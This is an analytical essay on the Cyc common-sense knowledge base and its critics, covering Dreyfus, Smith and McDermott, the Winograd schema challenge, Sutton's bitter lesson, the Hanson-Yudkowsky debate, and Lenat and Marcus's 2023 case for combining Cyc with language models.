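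It may not have mattered much in practice. Each query had more than 150 adjustable settings, such as a time limit and a maximum number of steps, and in 2007 the builders found six combinations that were enough to answer nearly all the queries they tried. But those were the company's own test queries, and a system meant to have common sense has to answer questions its builders didn't think of.

### What a sentence means

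Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, reviewed the longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He complained that they had gone straight from broad intuitions, such as that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, to detailed engineering. In his view, they had skipped the work in between, on what knowledge is and how symbols in a machine get their meaning. Smith thought that what a statement means depends on its context and on how people use it.

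Dreyfus gives "George Bush is President of the United States" as an example of the knowledge Lenat wanted to capture. That statement was true in 1992, false by the end of January 1993, and true again in 2001, when George W. Bush took office.

Cyc's builders ran into a harder case in their first year. An encyclopedia article said that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things that this could mean, and gave each its own relation in Cyc:

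1. The actual length of a grebe's wing, measured against a metre stick.
2. The length you would expect, knowing that grebes are aquatic birds.
3. The length you would expect, knowing the size of a grebe's other parts.
4. The actual length divided by the length expected for an aquatic bird.
5. The actual length divided by the length expected from the grebe's other parts.
6. The result of (5) for grebes divided by the result of (5) for typical aquatic birds.

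The article uses the sixth meaning. Suppose a grebe's wing is 18 cm long and its body parts average 12 cm, a ratio of 1.5, while a typical aquatic bird has a ratio of 2. The grebe scores 1.5/2, or 0.75, so its wings count as small. A grebe twice the size would have 36 cm wings and the same score, so wings that are long in centimetres can still be small by this measure.

All six readings went into Cyc without trouble, and it could calculate the last three from other values. So the grebe example is evidence against the view that such facts can't be stated. But nothing in the sentence indicates which reading is right, and a person had to choose. Smith could say that understanding the sentence consisted in making that choice, and that Cyc only received the result. Lenat could say that the person chose using knowledge of birds and encyclopedias that Cyc would one day have. The example doesn't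 decide between them, but it shows why a single paragraph could take someone a whole day to enter.

Lenat dealt with context by writing it down too, in microtheories. In 1998 he listed twelve dimensions along which contexts vary, including time, place, culture and topic. For example, "Ronald Reagan is president" is true in a context where the time is 1985 and the place is the United States.

This worked, but by 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, who studied the version for researchers that year, found that choosing the right microtheory could easily take several minutes, even for a trained person who knew Cyc well. At three minutes each, ten million such choices would take about 250 person-years. Not every assertion needs a fresh choice, but people talking to each other make this kind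 of choice constantly without noticing. The finding shows that expressing context is a large part of the work, though not that it is impossible.

As for the missing groundwork, Lenat and Feigenbaum thought AI already had plenty of theories about the mechanisms of intelligence, and that researchers should now build something large and see what surprises it produced. Lenat also came to think that bad categories do little harm. In 1986 he saw the ontology of a rival Japanese project, which began by dividing everything into things with souls and things without. Large trees had souls and small trees didn't, so the team had to enter the fact that trees need water once for each kind. Lenat thought this duplication was the only drawback.

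When Cyc's builders moved from frames to CycL around 1990, they had to re-enter their material by hand. By 1995 they had put about 100 person-years into a million assertions in the new language. Smith could fairly call this the result of skipping the groundwork. Lenat could answer that nobody would have known what the language needed without trying to use it, and he would probably be right too.

### Whether ordinary reasoning is deduction

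Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had tried to formalise common sense before he turned against the idea in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Reichgelt (1987), summarising the article, listed him among those who had held the position it attacked. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, mentioned disillusioned Communists who become fiercer than any born conservative, but thought McDermott too reasonable to be compared to them. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, took McDermott to be attacking the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and largely agreed with the criticism.

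The conclusion of a deduction must be true if its premises are, but much everyday thinking offers no such guarantee. If infections cause fevers and a patient has a fever, an infection would explain the fever, but the patient may not have one. Planning isn't deduction either, because true statements about the world don't normally entail what you should do next. If McDermott is right, a perfect deductive program with all of common sense entered correctly would still do only a small part of ordinary thinking.

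Lenat and Feigenbaum never claimed that thinking was deduction, so this objection only partly applies to them. They made fun of researchers who wished they could "axiomatize the world, and deduce everything". They listed induction, generalisation and analogy beside deduction as methods that AI already understood well enough, so that knowledge was the bottleneck. The disagreement is about whether AI did understand these methods well enough. Their rule for analogy was that if two things have some unexplained similarities, it's worth looking for more. Dreyfus objected that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so the rule gives a program no way to choose where to start.

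McDermott's doubts applied more to Cyc after the change of language, because it then worked mainly by deriving conclusions from logical assertions. He still held these doubts in his 1993 review of Lenat and Guha's book about Cyc. In their reply to the reviewers that year, Guha and Lenat wrote that the most promising short-term uses were mundane ones, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases, rather than traditional AI problems. Deduction is mostly enough for such jobs, so the plan made business sense but did little to answer McDermott's doubts.

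Only about 5% of Cyc's knowledge held without exceptions, so very little of it was suitable for ordinary deduction. The rest held by default, which also slows reasoning, because the program has to spend time looking for counterarguments instead of stopping at one valid proof.

Defaults can also give the wrong answer when every statement is right. Steve Hanks and McDermott published the standard example in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. The program has a default that things stay as they are, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But in another possible story, the gun somehow comes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story has exactly one departure from the default, Fred's death in the first and the unloading in the second, so the logics Hanks and McDermott examined gave no grounds for preferring the first. Researchers later found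 several repairs, but the difficulty was entirely in the reasoning and not in a missing fact about guns.

Even people who believed in logic disagreed about what to write down. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), John McCarthy wrote that Patrick Hayes's well-known attempt to formalise everyday physics was on the wrong track, and that it wasn't obvious how to set up a general framework for the subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum avoided the problem by doing without a theory. They hoped that whatever encyclopedia writers took for granted about water, for example, would be close to what everyone knows about it.

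### How much there is to enter

Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. The journalist Clive Thompson explained in 2001 that Cyc contained the fact that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, and had applied it to the statue as well. Nobody had entered the fact that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape, because nobody had thought it necessary.

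Adding one sentence fixes the melted statue mistake, so the missing common sense was something people could express but had not yet entered. Most of the mistakes people recount about Cyc are like this, which seems to favour Lenat over Dreyfus, but they are a biased sample because Cyc's builders could recognise a gap most easily when they could say what would fill it. If some common sense is impossible to state, its absence would not appear on a list of missing statements, and would look more like Cyc being unhelpful in ways that are hard to specify.

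How many such sentences are there? According to Dreyfus's 1998 lecture, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, once thought that about 100,000 facts would do. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at under a million frames, and had three estimates that roughly agreed:

- 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each make 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project expected to need 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
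- Minsky reckoned that people form four lasting memories an hour, which over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum counted between birth and the age of 21 makes 800,000.

By 1990, Lenat and colleagues were aiming for about 100 million axioms. This may be consistent with the earlier figure, because a million concepts with a hundred statements about each would make 100 million. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count articles, words and memories, which already come in separate pieces. If Dreyfus was right that know-how cannot be written down as statements, all three methods would have missed it.

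Cyc tested whether people could write 100 million statements of common sense by hand, and over four decades they didn't. The project therefore couldn't show whether that many would have been enough.

Lenat had always expected Cyc to acquire most of its knowledge eventually by reading. In 1994 he and Guha reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of USA Today. In 2006, Kathy Panton and colleagues at Cycorp described a system that combined several ways of parsing English with checks against what Cyc already contained. Human reviewers judged about half of the CycL sentences it produced to be correct. At that accuracy, a person has to check every sentence, so the system was still far from learning by itself.

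The other half may have failed because CycL can't express much of what English can, or because the program picked the wrong CycL sentence when a right one was available. Cycorp could have found out by asking two trained people to translate each failed sentence independently. If their translations usually supported the same conclusions, the program was at fault. If they usually didn't, even though both people had understood the English, Smith and Dreyfus would have had much better evidence for their view than either produced.

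## Hand-coded knowledge against learning from data

The most common lesson people draw from Cyc today is that writing down common sense by hand is a waste of effort, because programs that learn from data will overtake hand-written ones. People can accept this lesson without agreeing with Dreyfus that common sense can't be written down.

They usually cite a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, set out the argument in four steps:

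1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it's satisfying to do.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more and more computing power into search and learning.

Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform best.

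He gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition that the Pentagon's research agency ran in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and cylinders.

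Sutton never mentions Cyc, which fits his four steps less neatly than his own examples do. In chess and speech recognition, both sides had scores on the same task, so anyone could see the hand-built programs fall behind. Cyc has so few published scores that nobody can say whether or when its knowledge stopped helping.

Faster computers let Cyc draw more conclusions from its assertions, but people still had to write the assertions. Lenat and Marcus (2023) reported in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting got longer.

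Lenat agreed with Sutton about speech. In an interview for the podcast Voices in AI, he recalled that his colleague Bill Woods had asked people how they understood spoken language and built a program from their answers, which was "a complete flop". Lenat concluded that people can't explain how they perceive things. He thought they could explain complicated expert work much better than the things "everyone just automatically does all the time". But people also use common sense automatically. Lenat could rightly reply that the facts involved, such as that big things don't fit into smaller ones, are still easy to state, but that doesn't explain how people know when to use them.

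### Do language models avoid human knowledge?

Sutton himself isn't sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Dwarkesh Patel raised the question in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, and Sutton said that they clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of an approach that relies on human knowledge being eventually surpassed.

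Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. His prediction may turn out to be right, but for now developers do roughly what Patel described. They first train a model on text, then improve it by trial and error on tasks where they can check the answers.

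Rogers (2026) quotes the same remark of Sutton's and describes it as a "human knowledge loophole" in the bitter lesson. This matters for Cyc because both Cyc and language models got most of what they contain from people, so the contest was between two ways of acquiring human knowledge. Cycorp paid people to translate their knowledge into logic, while language models learn from what people had already written for each other.

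### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "fake knowledge"

Lenat's main argument against starting with data was that learning happens at the edge of what you already know, so a learner with almost no knowledge soon stalls, as he thought Eurisko had. Lenat and Marcus later gave the example of a robot that might need an enormous number of spills and accidents to learn to clean a hotel room, while a person needs only a little practice because of everything they already know. On this view, hand-coding complements learning by supplying the knowledge that makes it possible. In 1995 Lenat thought Cyc was approaching the point where it knew enough to support learning, and he found it ironic that everyone else had just become pessimistic about symbolic AI.

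The economist Robin Hanson defended this argument during a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc afterwards. Hanson (2008) replied in *I Heart Cyc* that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson its builder drew from it. Lenat had decided that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers pay too much attention to how the programs are designed. Guha and Lenat had made the same point in 1993, saying that you only get so far with "empty AIR", meaning architecture, implementation and representation.

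The debate was about whether an AI could suddenly become far more capable by redesigning itself. Such a jump is less likely if knowledge matters more than design, which is partly why Hanson cared about Cyc. He thought Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense, so he wasn't predicting success soon.

Yudkowsky answered that nearly everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random codes and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with some arithmetic and simple logic, and nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that if someone replaced every word you heard with a random code, you couldn't hold a conversation either.

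Lenat had made almost the same complaint about expert systems in 1985, when he said that the doctor's rule only linked code F083 to code F002. His remedy was to add many more links. Language models give this remedy some support, because they also handle words as numbered codes, and shuffling the numbers before training would not affect how well they learn. So a system can give sensible answers about the world using only relations between arbitrary codes, if it has enough of them. But language models learned theirs from vast amounts of text, and Cyc's few tens of millions of assertions may have been far too few.

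Yudkowsky also compared Cyc to a chimpanzee, whose mind he thought was hugely more sophisticated. You can train a chimp to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already did many things chimps can't, and that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to start from.

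Yudkowsky's reasoning is clearer in his earlier parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007). It describes people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. They build calculators by typing in facts such as "seven plus six equals thirteen", and the machines fail at 200 plus 200 because nobody has entered the answer. The builders need to understand addition. This is a good criticism of a program that can only repeat its entries, but Cyc could infer some new facts.

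In the parable, Yudkowsky also makes fun of approaches other than hand entry. Some characters want a calculator that reads arithmetic facts on the web, one with as much computing power as a brain, or a neural network that learns to add without its builders ever understanding how. Yudkowsky wrote that such clever ideas never work. Language models come fairly close to combining all three, and they do work. He was right to expect little from Cyc, but his reasons would also have ruled out language models.

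Hanson also made a prediction that went wrong. He expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's, since no other source matched its size and range. The projects that succeeded used ordinary text instead. By 2011 he allowed that Lenat had perhaps "sought the wrong content or format". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post scoring the whole debate, put Hanson slightly ahead. Commenters disagreed about many of the scores, but one argued in Hanson's favour that the most successful systems relied heavily on imitating people, a point that resembles Sutton's.

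### The pronoun test

In 1995 Lenat claimed that statistics could never determine who "they" referred to in sentences about police and demonstrators. He was adapting an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Changing the verb from "feared" to "advocated" changes the meaning of "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The obvious explanation is that readers know why councils refuse permits and who is likely to want violence.

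In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test of machine understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The rules were meant to exclude shortcuts. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus because "it" was going so fast doesn't qualify either, because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The examiners would use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick such as picking the nearest noun would score 50%, while people score about 95%.

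Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences.

At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best answered 58% correctly. Most of the others used hand-built knowledge, but their builders had put in only what the published examples needed, so these programs did no better than chance on new problems. Hand-coding did poorly, but the competition didn't test a knowledge base as broad as Cyc.

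Learned models then improved quickly. In 2018, systems based on BERT, an early language model, did no better on a version of the test than always guessing the most common answer. In May 2019 a system by Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Researchers first trained the successful models to predict words in huge amounts of text, then usually gave them some extra training on pronoun problems. A simple way to use such a model is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and see which sentence the model rates as more probable.

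That disproves Lenat's claim about statistics, but it doesn't show that the 2019 models had common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the test's creators, concluded that they didn't. They cited Trichelair and colleagues, who had found in 2018 that simple association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For instance, if a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs. Another group found that scores dropped considerably under stricter testing. The sentences also cover only part of common sense, with hardly anything on crafts and almost nothing on what people believe about each other's beliefs.

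The creators had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same. Lenat made much the same assumption when he concluded that somebody had to enter whatever a reader must know. Cycorp's staff used such pronouns to decide what to write next. From "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", they would take the fact that horses have heads and barns don't. They would then generalise it to animals, and add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

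The original sentences are a weak test of the models of 2026, whose training data probably included them and their answers. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, and can usually work out what a pronoun refers to and explain why. They still make mistakes, but the doubts from 2022 about models trained to pass one narrow test don't apply to them.

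### Lenat's last defence of Cyc

Lenat and Marcus published their paper in the summer of 2023, shortly before Lenat died. They argued that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning behind it, and listed 16 abilities that an AI would need before people could trust it with important decisions.

| Requirement | What the AI should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Trace an answer back to its sources and first principles |
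| Deduction | Work out that Andorra has borders, since it is a country and countries have borders |
| Induction | See one eight-legged animal of a new species and expect the rest to have eight legs |
| Analogy | Draw on distant and seemingly unrelated subjects |
| Abduction | Choose the best explanation, such as that these are the same chairs as last night |
| Theory of mind | Keep track of what other people know and want, and of its own limits |
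| Quantifiers | See that all Swedes share a king but not a mother |
| Modals | Follow what one person hopes another believes a third is planning |
| Defeasibility | Change its conclusions when new facts arrive |
| Pro and con arguments | Weigh reasons when no answer is clearly right |
| Contexts | Separate what holds at different times, in different places or in different belief systems |
| Meta-knowledge | Judge what it knows and whether its approach is working |
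| Explicit ethics | Follow principles that the people it affects can inspect |
| Speed | Answer fast enough for the job |
| Language and embodiment | Converse, see and move as well as the job requires |
| Knowledge | Combine broad common sense with looking things up |

Most of these are reasonable to want, but the list closely matches what Cyc's builders had been working on. Lenat and Marcus described how Cyc approached some of the 16 and gave no test scores for any of them. Their evidence against language models was mostly examples of mistakes. In one, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Current models rarely have trouble with questions like that.

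Their worked example of Cyc's kind of reasoning starts with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules of thumb, each written in logic. The rule that people love their children looks like this:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x is a parent of y, x loves y. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

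1. A daughter is one of your children, so the person loves her.
2. People who see something happen know who is doing what, so the person knows that she is walking.
3. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

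To find this argument, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. An advantage of Cyc's approach is that anyone who doubts the answer can check which rule each step used. A language model can write an equally clear explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

But a clear argument can still be wrong, since all six rules are only usually true and some parents do cry. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc did look for opposing arguments, but this helped only if someone had entered the facts those arguments needed.

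The example also makes Cyc's reasoning look more general than it was in practice. Lenat wrote in a footnote that Cycorp had switched off the most general inference engine, leaving the specialised ones, because more than a million queries in a row had fallen back on it and run out of time. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote another engine based on the answer. The staff therefore had to hand-code many of Cyc's fast reasoning methods as well as its knowledge, which is close to what Sutton warned against.

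### Combining the two

Lenat and Marcus didn't propose that Cyc should replace language models. They acknowledged that Cyc often didn't know enough, was often too slow, and was worse at conversation. They suggested five ways to combine the two:

- Cyc could check what a language model writes and reject false statements.
- It could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for language models to train on.
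- Language models could translate English into CycL, so that Cyc finally got its knowledge by reading.
- Cyc could work out further consequences of a conversation and pass them back to the model.
- It could supply reasons and sources for the model's answers.

The second idea depends on the claim that the most basic common sense never gets written down. For example, nobody bothers to write that people believe cats can breathe. But text is full of indirect evidence, such as stories about pets that choke or drown, and language models seem to learn a great deal from it. So the gap Cyc was supposed to fill was smaller than Lenat and Marcus thought.

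Lenat and Marcus did try the third idea on a small scale. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed Cyc's team at first, until they noticed that it had made the date, rather than the person, the thing touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such mistakes. They also planned to train the translator by having Cyc turn its own assertions into English, having the model translate them back, and having Cyc correct the model against the originals. They reported no results from this training.

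A project with the Cleveland Clinic came closest to a working combination, pairing Cyc with ordinary statistics. Researchers had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, for instance from a mutation through a protein to bone loss. A good chain also predicted something else the researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. The division of labour is sensible, but Lenat and Marcus gave no figures for how many explanations held up.

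*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up the 16 requirements and adds two. It agrees that language models are still brittle, but describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and says that its reception outside Cycorp has been lukewarm. Cycorp's secrecy is an obstacle here too, because other researchers have no access to Cyc and so can't easily test it in combination with a language model.

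AI systems now combine learning with formal logic very successfully to write mathematical proofs, though this isn't the combination Lenat wanted. They write the proofs in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof and the AI can try again.

Lean doesn't need a model of the everyday world. Mathematicians choose their definitions and axioms, and a valid proof from them has no exceptions. A checker like Lean could confirm that the smiling parent follows from the six rules, but it couldn't establish whether happy people smile. Cyc's builders had to supply such rules about the world, and those rules were the expensive part. When Patel asked about AI's success in mathematics, Sutton similarly said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling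 the physical world, which a program has to learn about.

### Was Lenat half right?

A generous reading is that Lenat was right that intelligence needs vast knowledge, and wrong only about how machines would have to get it. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Language models became useful across many subjects after being trained on more text than anyone could read. The pronoun test also fits his view that knowing more makes new things easier to learn, because the models that did best on it had already learned a great deal from other text.

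Lenat's case for hand-coding depended on the claim that a learner without a large stock of knowledge would stall. A language model starts training with random settings and no facts, and it doesn't stall. Predicting the next word gives it something to learn from the beginning, first which words go together and later what the sentences are about. Lenat was right that the programs of 1985 couldn't do this, but wrong to think that people had to supply the first few million facts before any program could.

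Lenat and Guha also underrated what they dismissed as empty AIR. Huge amounts of text were already online when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, but no program of the time could learn from it the way today's models do. Doing so took better neural network designs and much more computing power, so knowledge wasn't the only bottleneck.
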